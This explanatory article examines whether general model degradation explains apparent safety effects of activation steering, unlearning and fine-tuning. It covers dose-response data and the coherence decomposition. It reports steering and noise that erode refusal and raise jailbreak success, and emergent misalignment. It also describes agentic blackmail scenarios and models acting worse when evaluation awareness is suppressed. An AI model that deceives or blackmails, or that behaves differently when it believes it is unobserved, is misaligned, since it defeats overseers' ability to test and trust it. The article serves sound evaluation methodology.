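# General model degradation as a rival explanation for apparent safety effects

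## How general damage can look like a safety effect

General degradation is a loss of coherence or ability in a language model that extends well beyond the behaviour a researcher meant to change. It matters in AI safety because much of the field's evidence comes from interventions, in which researchers deliberately change a model's internal activations, weights or training and then measure its behaviour. A model that can barely form a sentence will deceive less and fail to answer questions about pathogens, just as it would after a successful intervention. A researcher who sees these results may therefore wrongly conclude that the change reached whatever in the model produced the deception or held the knowledge.

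Four kinds of intervention recur in this literature. One is activation steering, which doesn't change the model's weights. While the model generates text, the researcher adds a steering vector, which is a direction in the space of the model's internal activations. The activation x at some layer becomes x + αv, where v has length one and the coefficient α sets the strength. A common way to find v is to run the model on pairs of contrasting prompts, subtract the activations for one member of each pair from those for the other, and average the differences. *STEERCHECK* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) audits this method.

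Unlearning is further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a finished model. The researcher supplies a forget set, which contains the knowledge to remove, and a retain set, on which the model's behavior should stay the same. Typical methods raise the model's error on the forget set while keeping it low on the retain set.

Ablation means removing or overwriting a component, direction or feature inside the model to see what depends on it. For instance, a researcher ablates a direction v by subtracting from each activation x the part that lies along v, which leaves x − (x·v)v.

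In narrow fine-tuning studies, researchers train a model on a small, specialised dataset and then test for changes in its behaviour outside that domain. The best-known result is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on data as narrow as insecure code behaves harmfully in a broad range of contexts.

### Two claims and two causal paths

A study that uses any of these methods usually claims both that the behaviour changed and that it changed because the intervention acted on the mechanism the study names. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) make much the same distinction in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML. They use "behavioural claim" for a description of how often a behaviour occurs in a given setting, under a given evaluator. A causal-mechanistic claim explains why the behaviour occurs, and it needs interventions and tests of alternative explanations.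 They count general capability loss among the alternatives that research on emergent misalignment has examined too little, though they grant that some studies report benchmark scores that hardly change after fine-tuning.

Luo and colleagues describe the same problem for steering. A score may change because the steering vector acts on the intended concept, disrupts the model broadly, reflects an accident of how the researcher built it, or makes the model tend to contradict the user.

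Suppose a study uses a steering vector to suppress deception, its target behaviour (the behaviour it claims to have changed). The vector may work as intended, weakening an internal representation that the model uses when it misleads people, so that it misleads them less often. Or the vector may disturb everything else that shares those activations, so that the model loses track of the prompt and its replies no longer contain anything definite enough to be a lie. Either effect can produce the same drop in the number of lies the judge records. An intervention may well have both effects at once, so it is useful to ask how much of the drop each one caused.

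Some studies have gone a fair way towards answering this objection. Gupta and colleagues cite the work of Arditi and colleagues (2024) on refusal as a good precedent. Arditi's group identified a single direction in the activations of several open-weight models and found that ablating it stopped the models from refusing harmful prompts. They also checked that scores on general capability benchmarks stayed near their earlier level. That check helps to measure specificity, the degree to which an intervention changes the target behaviour and leaves other behaviours alone.

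Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, took a refusal direction from a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, and mapped it into Falcon-Mamba, a state-space model that uses a recurrent state instead of attention. When they removed the mapped direction, Falcon-Mamba answered attacks that it would otherwise refuse. Removing a random direction of the same size had far less effect. The random direction is a matched control, an intervention of equal strength without the intended content. If any removal of that size would have broken refusal, removing the random direction should have broken it too. Luo and colleagues caution that random directions are a lenient comparison, because in such a large space nearly all of them are almost at right angles to the vector being tested.

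### Degradation, guardrail erosion and non-specific effects

"Damage" covers at least three different conditions, and a check that detects one of them can miss the others.

General degradation is the crudest rival explanation for an apparent safety effect. Shahani and Scheutz (2025), in *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails*, added random noise to every activation layer of a range of open-weight models, increasing the amount step by step. One model, Qwen2.5, went straight from coherent refusals to gibberish or no output. This could be mistaken for a change specific to harmful requests only if nobody read the replies.

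Guardrail erosion is the loss of trained safety behaviour, such as refusal, in a model that otherwise still works. This happened unintentionally in *Steering Awareness* (2025), which trained Qwen 2.5 32B to notice when someone had steered its activations, a skill with no obvious bearing on harmful requests. Without steering, the original model complied with 1% of 100 requests from AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful prompts, and the retrained model complied with 23%. The training mix included ordinary instruction data meant to preserve the model's general behaviour, but this evidently did not preserve its refusals. The paper's explanation is that fine-tuning partly undid the earlier safety training.

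A non-specific effect is a change in the target behaviour that many unrelated interventions of the same strength would also cause, with or without a measurable loss of ability. The change can even be an improvement. *Translating Inference-Time Control to Radiology Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes attempts to steer medical models that look for pneumonia in chest X-rays. Steering changed the models' F1 scores (which account for both missed cases and false alarms) by large amounts. The experimenters then tried 20 random vectors of the same size at the same layer. In several conditions, most plainly in the model CheXOne, the chosen vector did not clearly stand out from the random ones. Steering in almost any direction had shifted the model's threshold for answering "yes", which raised the score without making the model better at recognising pneumonia. One vector, in the model MedGemma,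 did exceed the random range, so it was possible to pass the test.

These conditions overlap. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) steered several model families in random directions and saw compliance with harmful requests rise from 0% to between 1% and 13%. This rise is guardrail erosion, and it is also a non-specific effect because the directions were random. At one of the strengths they tested, accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell by less than one per cent, so there was hardly any general degradation that an exam of this kind could detect. A researcher who had steered with a meaningful vector and seen refusals drop while MMLU stayed intact might easily have attributed the drop to the vector's meaning.

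Fine-tuning on harmless data can also produce responses that count as misaligned. Gupta and colleagues trained Llama3.1-8B on two innocuous but odd datasets, one of unpopular aesthetic preferences and one of scatological material. Among the coherent responses, 5.88% in the aesthetic case and 4.52% in the scatological case met the criteria for emergent misalignment. Because these rates cover only coherent responses, gibberish cannot explain them. Researchers who measure a rate of a few per cent after training on insecure code need a similar baseline, from the same model and the same judge, before attributing the whole rate to the insecure code.

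Evidence from steering counts against the simple view that guardrail erosion is just an early stage of general degradation. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) reports that steering Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct towards sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, raised the average success of seven jailbreak attacks by 10.6 percentage points. For several behaviours, the experimenters learned which component of the steering vector harmed safety. Removing the average of these components from the sycophancy vector cut the rise to 4.7 points and left the model as sycophantic as intended. Removing a component learned for that particular vector instead brought attack success below the unsteered level. A broad loss of ability would be unlikely to disappear when one direction was removed and the intended effect remained. The erosion here seems to come from a separable part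 of the vector, distinct from both the sycophancy and any general degradation.

It is still unclear why steering towards other behaviours affects refusal. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that steering towards sycophancy or openness generally raised attack success, while steering towards coordination with AI, which the paper calls a neutral behaviour, lowered it. Since the effects had no consistent relation to what the behaviours mean, the paper suggests a geometric cause, in which the vectors may interfere with a small shared region of activation space that refusal depends on. Korznikov and colleagues looked for a similar overlap among features that broke refusal in Llama and found almost no alignment with a known refusal direction. The findings are compatible if refusal depends on more than one direction, but the geometric account is not settled.

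### The coherence decomposition

Coherence means that a response is intelligible and answers the prompt. Researchers usually have an LLM judge, a second language model that scores the responses of the first, rate it from 0 to 100, and they treat everything below some threshold as incoherent. Once each response falls on one side or the other, elementary probability splits the rate of any behaviour into two parts:

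P(behaviour) = P(coherent) × P(behaviour given coherent) + P(incoherent) × P(behaviour given incoherent).

Many behaviours of interest in safety research cannot occur in incoherent text. Nobody can blackmail an executive or set out a working synthesis route in word salad. For those behaviours the second part is zero, which leaves

P(behaviour) = P(coherent) × P(behaviour given coherent).

Suppose that 98% of a model's responses are coherent and 40% of those are deceptive. The observed rate of deception is 0.98 × 0.40, or about 39%. An intervention then damages the model so that only half of its responses are coherent, but 40% of those are still deceptive. The observed rate falls to 0.50 × 0.40, or 20%. A paper could truthfully report that the intervention cut deception by nearly half, even though the model's coherent responses are as likely to be deceptive as before.

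The observed rate after the intervention, divided by the observed rate before it, equals the ratio of the coherence rates times the ratio of the conditional rates. In the example, the coherence ratio is 0.50/0.98, or about 0.51, and the conditional ratio is 1, so the entire fall in the observed rate comes from loss of coherence.

Under a different scoring rule, the same damage as in the deception example raises the observed rate instead of lowering it. Suppose that the target behaviour is "does not refuse", that 40% of coherent responses do not refuse, and that the scorer counts every incoherent response as a non-refusal. The second part of the full formula is then no longer zero. As the share of coherent responses falls from 98% to 50%, the observed rate rises from 0.98 × 0.40 + 0.02 × 1, about 41%, to 0.50 × 0.40 + 0.50 × 1, which is 70%. The model appears to have lost much of its safety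 training, even though its coherent responses refuse as often as before.

Korznikov and colleagues chose the opposite rule. Their judge always classed incoherent or repetitive responses as safe, so that the compliance rate would include only harmful content someone could act on. That is a sensible way to measure danger, but it makes their compliance rate a product of the kind described above. As steering gets stronger, compliance among coherent responses can rise while coherence falls. In one of their models, Falcon3-7B, harmful compliance rose with steering strength and then fell as the text became incoherent. Someone who tested only a strong setting could have concluded that steering has little effect on this model's safety.

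The decomposition has limits. The responses that stay coherent may not be a representative sample of what the model would have said, so dropping the rest can bias the conditional rate. Coherence is also a matter of degree, and a model can lose a good deal of ability while still writing smooth prose. Shahani and Scheutz saw polished solutions to mathematics problems that contained uncorrected arithmetic errors. The coherence term therefore captures only the cruder part of general degradation. The rest affects the conditional rate, where it is easy to mistake for a change of disposition.

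### How damage reaches the score

Which scores move, and in which direction, depends on how a study turns text into numbers.

Hazardous knowledge is often measured with four-option multiple-choice questions. A model that knows nothing about the subject scores about 25% by guessing. A model that can no longer parse the questions gets the same score, and so does one that always answers "A", if the correct letters are evenly spread. An unlearning procedure could therefore reduce accuracy to chance by removing either the model's knowledge of virology or its ability to read. Partial damage causes a smaller drop. If an intact model answers 65% of the questions correctly and damage reduces it to guessing on a random half of them, its accuracy becomes 0.5 × 65% + 0.5 × 25%, or 45%. This twenty-point drop looks like substantial unlearning, although the damage has nothing to do with the subject of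 the questions.

Open-ended questions raise a related problem when the scorer compares the reply with a reference answer by text overlap. Measures such as ROUGE count the words or sequences of words that the two share. If the answer is the name of a town, a fluent "I don't know where she was born" and a page of repeated commas both score close to zero. A low score shows that the reply lacks the expected words, and the easiest way to get one is to make the model produce gibberish.

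Keyword scoring, common in work on refusal, searches replies for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" and counts any reply without one as compliance. Broken text rarely contains these phrases, so a model that produces gibberish usually counts as compliant. A model stuck repeating "I cannot" would wrongly count as refusing.

Bosco and Srinivasan's experiments show that a setting that strengthens refusal can be close to one that breaks the model. They added a refusal direction to the activations. This strengthened refusal when they estimated the direction from each layer's individual output, but the text degenerated when they estimated it from the running sum of all the layers' outputs. A judge that looks only for harmful content would find little in degenerate text and could score a broken model as well defended. Bosco and Srinivasan kept the strength below the point where generation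 broke down, and they measured general accuracy with and without the intervention.

Rigid scoring can also distort measurements of ability. Shahani and Scheutz graded arithmetic word problems by taking the last number in the reply, because their models often didn't use the prescribed answer format. With a stricter script, a decline in following the format would have looked like a decline in mathematical ability.

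General damage also reduces misconduct that takes several steps, because the model becomes less able to carry it out. In the agentic tests that developers now use, a model may have to read a company's email, notice that an executive has a secret, connect the secret with a plan to shut the model down, and write a message that exploits it. If the model must get k steps right, and each succeeds independently with probability p, it completes the scheme with probability p^k. For five steps, a fall in p from 0.95 to 0.85 cuts the chance of completing the scheme from 77% to 44%. A benchmark of short questions might show the ten-point drop in per-step reliability as a modest decline, even though the rate of completed misconduct has fallen by 33 points.

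Shahani and Scheutz found some evidence that long tasks suffer in this way. They gave a reasoning model 15 problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition for American schools, and added noise to its activations. Without noise, it solved 4. At the two heaviest noise settings, it solved an average of 0.8 and 1.4, although most of its attempts still set up the equations and ordered the steps much as before. This is only weak evidence, because the sample is tiny and the model did about as well with lighter noise as with none.

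In a LessWrong discussion under a post in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, safety researchers argued about whether general damage could explain good behaviour in a test that Anthropic ran on its model Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of being evaluated, to see whether it would behave worse. One commenter objected that this kind of suppression, called ablation, lowers a model's performance considerably and that serious misalignment probably depends on high intelligence, so good behaviour from an ablated model is weak evidence. Another replied that controls that lower performance equally could separate the effect of the damage from the effect of suppressing evaluation awareness. The objector was only partly persuaded, because such a comparison shows how a slightly weaker model behaves, and the concern is the most capable model. The reply was that misalignment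 should change smoothly across small differences in ability, so results from a lightly damaged model still limit how misaligned the intact one could be. The objector thought there might instead be a threshold of ability below which a model shows no misalignment. A control for damage cannot settle this disagreement, because it is about how more capable, undamaged models would behave.

Refusal is unusual because it can disappear while nearly everything else still works. *Steering Externalities* (2026) offers a reason. The first few tokens of a reply (the word fragments a model generates one at a time) largely decide whether it becomes a refusal or an answer, and benign steering makes refusing openers less likely and compliant or structured ones more likely. A small push can be enough. A refusing opener with a probability of 0.9 has log-odds of about 2.2, so lowering the log-odds by that amount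 makes refusing and complying equally likely. The paper also describes how steering can move the model's internal representations of harmful requests towards the region that harmless ones normally occupy, which narrows the margin between the two.

The noise experiments partly fit this picture. Shahani and Scheutz raised harmful output by up to 27% in text that remained readable. Their procedure favoured such a result, since they searched for noise levels that changed the score significantly and left the output coherent. They showed that most of the models they tested have a range of noise levels in which refusal weakens but fluency does not. They did not set out to measure how wide this range is, and they found none for Qwen2.5. They attribute its resilience to a stage of reinforcement learning late in its training, which may be right, though the contrast rests on a single model.

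### When the direction of a change counts against damage

Damage can make a model look safer or less safe. It looks safer when misconduct that takes skill becomes rarer, or when hazardous knowledge seems to disappear. It looks less safe when refusal becomes rarer, which also happens even though refusing takes almost no skill. The direction is often predictable for a given behaviour and scorer, so a researcher can write the prediction down in advance. A result that goes the other way is then evidence against damage as the cause.

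The test on Claude Opus 4.6 is one such case. Anthropic's system card, as quoted in the LessWrong discussion, reports that suppressing one representation of being tested moderately increased misaligned behaviour, while random vectors had substantially smaller effects. If suppression had only made the model less competent, misaligned behaviour should have fallen, so the result is evidence against that form of damage. Guardrail erosion, another form of damage, could still explain the increase.

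Reversing the sign of a vector gives a further prediction. If adding a vector changes behaviour only because it damages the model, subtracting the same vector should damage it as well, and the score should move the same way both times. *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* describes a vector built from 270 pairs of prompts, which pushes a model towards treating its reader as an automated grader in one direction and as a human evaluator in the other. In two multi-step scenarios, one about murder and one about corporate espionage, steering towards the automated grader made the model more misaligned and steering towards the human made it less so. Plain loss of ability does not readily produce that pattern, although a third scenario, about blackmail, showed only a slight improvement when the experimenters steered towards the grader. Luo and colleagues ran a similar check on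 a vector against sycophancy. It moved their behaviour score by 4.2 and its exact negative moved the score by −3.9. (A stronger pattern still is double dissociation, in which two interventions each change one behaviour and spare the other.)

If reversing a steering vector's sign cleanly reverses its effect on behaviour, uniform damage is an unlikely explanation, but a vector can do this without carrying the content its makers intended. *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, the AI-generated news summary by Smith used as the source here, describes a replication on the open-weight model GLM-5. Vectors made from unrelated sentences, such as a pair about which shelf a book went on, changed blackmail rates as much as the intended vectors did, and their effects also depended on sign.

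## Activation steering: how output quality falls as strength rises

Of the four kinds of intervention, steering shows most clearly how damage builds up, because researchers can change its strength without changing anything else in the experiment.

### Building a vector from contrasting examples

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, built steering vectors for 50 behaviours, ranging from talking like a pirate to deceiving the user. For each behaviour, they wrote five prompts that bring it out and five that bring out its opposite or something neutral. They paired each prompt with 20 questions, which made 200 examples per behaviour, and ran these through Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 8B. They then subtracted the average layer 15 activation for the negative examples from the average for the positive ones, which largely cancels out whatever the two sets share, such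 as the subject of the questions. To steer the model, they multiplied the resulting vector by a coefficient and added it at the same layer.

The subtraction keeps every average difference between the two sets, including unintended ones. If the positive prompts happen to be longer or angrier, the vector also captures length and anger. If there are few examples, it captures chance differences too. Bas and Novak found that they could apply a vegan-persona vector at higher coefficients before quality collapsed when they built it from more examples. They attribute this to lower noise, a plausible explanation because the noisy part of a vector disturbs the model without contributing to the behaviour.

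The steering direction can also come from a classifier. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 scenarios in which Llama-3.3-70B had supposedly made a mistake at work, such as missing a security hole in a code review, and a user asked about it. One version of the instructions ended by telling the model to report truthfully, and the other told it to deflect. Herbster and colleagues averaged the activations over each answer, trained a logistic regression to tell honest answers from dishonest ones, and used its weights as the steering direction. This direction was nearly the same as the one given by subtracting the average activations for dishonest answers from those for honest answers.

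A third method contrasts two models instead of two sets of prompts. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a copy of a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. They then gave the original and the copy the same prompts and averaged the differences between their activations. Adding this average to the original model's activations pushes them towards those of the fine-tuned copy, without changing the original model's weights.

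### What a strength of 3 means

The coefficients in these papers are in different units. For Cao and colleagues, a strength of 3 means three times the average shift that fine-tuning produced. In Herbster and colleagues' simplest method, it would mean three times the distance between the honest and dishonest averages. Bas and Novak's coefficients, which run from 1 to 20, multiply the raw difference between their two averages.

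A more comparable measure divides the size of the push by the typical size of the activations at that layer:

s = α‖v‖ / average ‖x‖,

where ‖ ‖ denotes the length of a vector and the average runs over ordinary text. If activations at some layer have a typical length of 100 and the researcher adds a vector of length 10, then s is 0.1.

This ratio also helps explain why damage grows with strength. Suppose v is at right angles to the activation x, which is roughly true of most pairs of directions in such a high-dimensional space. Adding the vector then rotates the activation by an angle whose tangent is s and lengthens it by a factor of √(1 + s²). At s = 0.1, the activation rotates by about 6 degrees and its length barely changes. At s = 1, it rotates by 45 degrees and becomes 41% longer. Most current language models rescale activations to a standard length before the next component uses them,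 which shrinks the original content to 1/√(1 + s²) of its size. That is 99.5% at s = 0.1, 71% at s = 1 and 32% at s = 3. At very high strengths, the activations for all prompts become nearly identical, so later layers have little information about what the user asked.

Output quality also depends on which layers are steered. The effects of steering several consecutive layers accumulate, and a change made at an early layer passes through more of the model.

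Even within one paper, two vectors applied with the same coefficient can move the activations by different amounts. Cao and colleagues built a second vector from a model they had fine-tuned on secure code, applied it at the same coefficient and layers as the insecure-code vector, and saw no harmful responses. But they did not rescale the two vectors to the same length, so the secure-code vector may simply have moved the activations less.

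### Why some directions cost more than others

Two pushes of equal length can do different amounts of damage. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, give a formula for this. They assume that a model represents concepts as directions in activation space, a common working hypothesis. If steering moves an activation from h to x, its alignment with some other concept f changes by fᵀ(x − h), where ᵀ marks the product that measures how far one vector extends along another. Squaring this change and averaging over all the concepts that the researcher did not mean to touch gives the collateral damage:

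D = (x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h), where Σ is the average of ffᵀ.

For plain addition, x − h is αv, so D = α² vᵀΣv. Doubling the strength therefore quadruples the damage by this measure. The factor vᵀΣv depends only on the direction. For example, suppose the space has two axes and Σ is diagonal with entries 9 and 1. A push of length one then gives D = 9 along the first axis, 1 along the second and 5 halfway between them. The damage is greatest along the first axis because many concepts lie close to it, and a push along it disturbs them all.

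Nobody can list all of a model's concepts, so Nguyen and colleagues estimate Σ from the activations that ordinary text produces. This penalizes steering more along heavily used directions. One could also argue for the opposite, because a model may tolerate variation along directions it uses all the time, while a push along a rarely used one may take it further from anything that occurred in training.

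The COAST steering method keeps the length of the activation fixed and requires a set degree of alignment with the target direction. Many activations satisfy both conditions. On a globe of possible activations with the target direction at the pole, they would form a circle of latitude. COAST searches this circle step by step for the point with the least collateral damage.

As evidence for the formula, Nguyen and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-14B at a range of strengths and found that damage (D) and accuracy had a correlation below −0.9 on each of six benchmarks. This is weaker support than it looks because stronger steering raises D and lowers accuracy whatever the geometry. The length of the push alone might predict the loss of accuracy almost as well.

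COAST is better compared with Slerp, an older method that rotates the activation straight towards the target without changing its length. Slerp would be the best choice if moving in any direction degraded the output equally. Averaged over strengths, Llama-3.2-3B complied with 54.8% of harmful requests under COAST and 52.7% under Slerp, with accuracy of 60.4% and 60.1% respectively. On Qwen2.5-14B, compliance was 6.9% under COAST and 7.6% under Slerp, and accuracy was 71.4% under both. These differences are small and do not all favour COAST. Plain addition did much worse. On Gemma-2-9B, Google's open-weight model, it reduced benchmark performance by 10–20% when strong enough to reach a compliance rate of 30–40%. Most of COAST's advantage over plain addition therefore seems to come from preserving the activation's length, which Slerp also does. Uneven geometry may still matter a good deal when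 a researcher chooses the target direction, since no search around the circle can avoid the degradation caused by moving towards it.

### A dose-response curve on Qwen3.5-27B

Cao and colleagues provide the clearest record of how a model's output changes as strength rises. They added their insecure-code vector to the first 16 layers of Qwen3.5-27B at five strengths and tested each strength on the 313 forbidden requests in the StrongREJECT benchmark. A judge scored every response for harm and for coherence, where the pass mark was 50 out of 100. The table gives their counts, and the last column is calculated from those counts.

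| Strength | Coherent responses | Coherent and harmful | Share of all 313 | Share of coherent responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 313 | 1 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 2 | not tabulated | 27 | 8.6% | at least 8.6% |
| 2.5 | not tabulated | 117 | 37.4% | at least 37.4% |
| 3 | 63 | 40 | 12.8% | 63.5% |
| 5 | 4 | 0 | 0% | 0 of 4 |

The share of all responses that were both coherent and harmful was almost the same at strength 1 as at strength 5. At strength 1 the model gave coherent answers, nearly all of them harmless. At strength 5 it no longer produced language, and its reply to one request began with a line break and end-of-text markers. Cao and colleagues warn against reading such output as refusal. An earlier version of their paper reported almost no misalignment under weak or strong steering and described the rise and fall in between as a phase transition. The revised version adds the coherence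 counts, distinguishes harmless answers under weak steering from incoherent output under strong steering, and no longer claims a phase transition.

The number of harmful responses that passed the gate fell from 117 at strength 2.5 to 40 at strength 3, but this doesn't show that the model became safer. Only 63 responses were coherent at strength 3, and nearly two-thirds of those were harmful. If at least 185 responses were coherent at strength 2.5, the harmful share of coherent responses rose between the two strengths.

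At strength 1 the coherence gate makes no difference, because every response passes, and the harmful rate is 0.3% with or without it. Cao and colleagues plot the ungated rate at the other strengths but don't tabulate it, though limits can be calculated from the counts. The ungated rate is at least 8.6% at strength 2 and at least 37.4% at strength 2.5. At strength 3, 250 responses failed the gate, so the rate is between 12.8%, if none of them was harmful, and 92.7%, if all were. At strength 5 it is between 0% and 98.7%. The true rates are probably well below these upper limits, because StrongREJECT counts a response as harmful only if it does not refuse and is more than minimally convincing or specific, and gibberish should rarely qualify. With a keyword scorer that counted every non-refusal as harmful, the ungated rate could have kept rising up to strength 5.

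Incoherence cannot explain the rise from 1 harmful response to 117, since all of these responses passed the coherence gate. Guardrail erosion could still explain it, since even random steering directions produced some harmful compliance in the experiments by Korznikov and colleagues.

The curve also depends on which layers are steered. In a separate comparison at strength 3, Cao and colleagues counted 105 coherent harmful responses when they steered only layers 22–25, and 1 when they steered only layers 24–25. Steering the first 16 layers at the same strength had produced 40 and ruined most of the output. The rates are not very stable even for a fixed choice of layers. For layers 22–25, the rate was 33.5% in the comparison but 23.3% in the paper's main experiment, which used the same model, benchmark and strength. In the main experiment the steering stopped three tokens into the answer, and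 Cao and colleagues do not state whether it did so in the comparison. A safe range of strengths found in one setup is therefore a poor guide to the safe range in another.

### Steering compared with prompting

Bas and Novak found a similar curve for other behaviours. As they raised the coefficient, the target trait became more pronounced, peaked at a low to moderate strength and then faded. Coherence and relevance to the question fell throughout and approached zero at the highest settings. A minority of behaviours, mostly involving format or style, kept responding to stronger steering. The distance between the positive and negative averages had almost no correlation with how well a vector worked (−0.045), so researchers can't use the size of the vector to choose a suitable strength.

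Averaged across all trials, coherence was 49.3 out of 100 under steering and about 88 under prompting, where the researchers told the model what persona to adopt. Relevance was 44.0 under steering, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models. These averages show that steering can badly damage output quality, but Bas and Novak do not link them to a particular steering strength. If the averages include the highest coefficients in the sweep, they make steering look worse than it would at a carefully chosen setting.

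Loss of relevance could also help explain one of Bas and Novak's more alarming results, that steering raised scores for hallucination, the invention of false information, by more than 60 points relative to prompting. They infer that hallucination and similar failings are easy to amplify because the model represents them distinctly. They may be right, but a model whose output has drifted from the question will also produce statements with no basis in it, and a judge could well score those as hallucination. Steering did much worse than prompting at imitating public figures, with a trait score of 51.4 against 89.1. General damage would also produce that result, because an imitation of Marie Curie needs facts about her life. Damage fits the results for personality traits less well, since steering scored 90.8 and prompting 87.9.

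Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, tested 23 methods, including four prompting or fine-tuning baselines, on two sizes of Gemma 2. They used SteerScope, a suite of 15 metrics that measures how clearly a response expresses a target concept, as well as fluency, relevance, knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness, resistance to jailbreaks and other properties. To account for the choice of strength, they tested each method with an adjustable strength across a range of settings and plotted the target effect against the average of 11 side effects.

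Expression of the target concept and side effects generally rose together. No activation method on either model expressed the concept more strongly than the prompting baseline without also having a larger average side effect. In that baseline, a language model turns the concept into a short instruction and puts it in front of the user's request.

Some scores for Gemma-2-2B, all on scales from 0 to 2, show how much the loss of quality differs between methods. Prompting raised expression of the concept by 0.96 and lowered relevance by 0.11 and fluency by 0.01. A-PSR, which learns a direction and varies the steering strength from token to token, raised expression by 1.31 but lowered relevance by 0.48 and fluency by 0.07. The plain difference of averages raised expression by only 0.31 and lowered relevance by 0.27 and fluency by 0.26. This last method is close to the one Bas and Novak used. In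 general, methods that extract a direction without training it did worse than those that learn one.

These results come from two fairly small models of one family, and the overall ranking gives each side effect equal weight. They also concern steering as a way to control a model, whereas a safety researcher may steer to find out what an internal representation does, which prompting cannot show. In SteerScope, a large effect on the target behaviour usually came with side effects, so such a study needs to measure them at the strength that produced its main result.

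### Whether moderate strengths avoid the problem

Defenders of steering can reply that nobody needs to use strengths that severely degrade a model's output. Bas and Novak cite Soo and colleagues (2025), who found that low steering scales changed behaviour while preserving capabilities, and that stronger interventions reduced capabilities progressively more.

Herbster and colleagues offer newer evidence for this view. They instructed Llama-3.3-70B to be dishonest and then steered it towards honesty with three methods. The simplest adds the same vector to every token's activation. The other two change an activation only if it falls on the dishonest side of a classifier's boundary. One moves it to a set value on the honest side, and the other reflects it across the boundary. At the best settings, honesty scores reached about 62 to 77 out of 100, and coherence stayed at about 87 to 89.

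The high coherence is partly a result of how they chose those settings. They looked for the greatest honesty among configurations that kept at least 90% of the coherence of an unsteered model with honest instructions. This is a reasonable way to choose a strength, and it shows that usable settings exist, but not that they are common. When Herbster and colleagues steered the same model towards compassion, uniform steering worked best at layer 29, and at high coefficients coherence fell severely beyond layer 30.

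Steering could also reduce a model's ability while its text stayed coherent. On benchmarks of knowledge and instruction-following, uniform steering did the most harm of the three methods. The reflecting method preserved ability best, and the method that moves activations to a set value reduced ability only when it steered Llama towards honesty. Part of the damage from uniform steering may therefore come from pushing tokens that needed no correction. In longer conversations, uniform steering also made the model repeat itself heavily, both within and between its turns, while the selective methods caused much less repetition.

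SteerScope gives a different reason not to treat every side effect as damage. At low strengths, some methods improved scores unrelated to the target, and reversing the direction removed or reversed the gain. Plain disruption does not readily explain this pattern. Yang and colleagues suggest that concepts are entangled, so that steering one changes others. They cite earlier evidence that includes a 2024 Anthropic case study by Durmus, Tamkin and colleagues on steering features inside a model to reduce social bias. Entanglement can cause side effects even at low strengths, so a moderate setting can preserve a model's abilities and still change behaviours the researcher did not mean to change.

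A strength that is moderate for one set of prompts can also be too high for another. Yang and colleagues chose a strength for each method on English prompts and then applied it in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. On Gemma-2-2B, the difference-of-averages method raised expression of the target concept by 0.31 both in English and in the other languages, but the loss of fluency grew from 0.26 in English to 0.58 in the others. Relevance fell more in the other languages than in English for 11 of the 13 methods they list, and fluency fell more for 9.

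## Unlearning: knowledge removed or a model broken

A steered model returns to normal when the researcher stops adding the vector, but unlearning is meant to make a model permanently worse at something. A low score on the forgotten topic can mean either that the knowledge was removed or that the model got worse in general. Better evidence is how much performance drops on other topics and whether the knowledge comes back.

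### Why gradient ascent has no stopping point

The usual unlearning objective adds two losses together:

L = L_forget + λ L_retain.

The first term raises the model's error on the forget set, the second keeps it low on the retain set, and λ sets the balance between them. The simplest choice for the first term is gradient ascent. Ordinary training minimises −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct text. Gradient ascent reverses the sign on the forget set and minimises log p.

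Log p has no lower limit. It is −4.6 when p is 1%, −13.8 when p is one in a million and −230 when p is one in 10¹⁰⁰. For practical purposes, the model has lost the answer by the time p is one in a million, but the objective still improves if training continues.

*Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) uses a simple classifier to show why gradient ascent doesn't slow down by itself. In ordinary training, each step moves the correct answer's score by an amount proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that answer. This amount shrinks towards zero as the model learns. Gradient ascent uses the same factor but lowers p, so the steps grow. The step is half its maximum size when p is 50%, and almost its full size when p is 0.1%. The weights keep moving at a steady rate, and because the model uses the same weights for everything else, its other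 abilities suffer too.

A retain term slows the collapse, but the objective still has no lower bound, because a large enough fall in log p will offset any finite rise in the retain loss.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on TOFU, a benchmark built on 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers about each. They trained Llama-2-7B-chat on all the authors and then tried to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of them. Because they controlled the training data, they could also train a reference model without the authors to be forgotten. They measured forgetting with a statistical test for differences between the unlearned model and this reference, and counted a p-value above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. On the 1% task, gradient ascent came closest to the reference at the sixth training step, with or without a retain term, and then quickly got worse. The best time to stop varied from case to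 case, and they could not identify a pattern.

Comparison with the reference model exposed the collapse. A model not trained on text about these authors would give fluent, wrong answers about them, so an unlearned model that produces gibberish fails the comparison. Safety researchers rarely have such a reference, because they would have to retrain a large model without any of the hazardous text. They usually rely on a low score on the forgotten topic instead.

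### Two methods with a floor

Negative preference optimization (NPO) replaces the gradient ascent term with

L_forget = (2/β) × average of log(1 + (p/p₀)^β),

where p₀ is the probability that the original model gave to the same text and β is a positive setting. The logarithm of a number greater than 1 is positive, so this loss can't fall below zero. Its effect on each example is that of gradient ascent multiplied by a weight, w = 2p^β / (p^β + p₀^β). At the start p equals p₀ and w is 1. With β = 1, the weight has dropped to about 0.02 by the time p is 1% of its original value. With β = 0.1 it is still 0.77, and as β approaches zero NPO turns back into gradient ascent.

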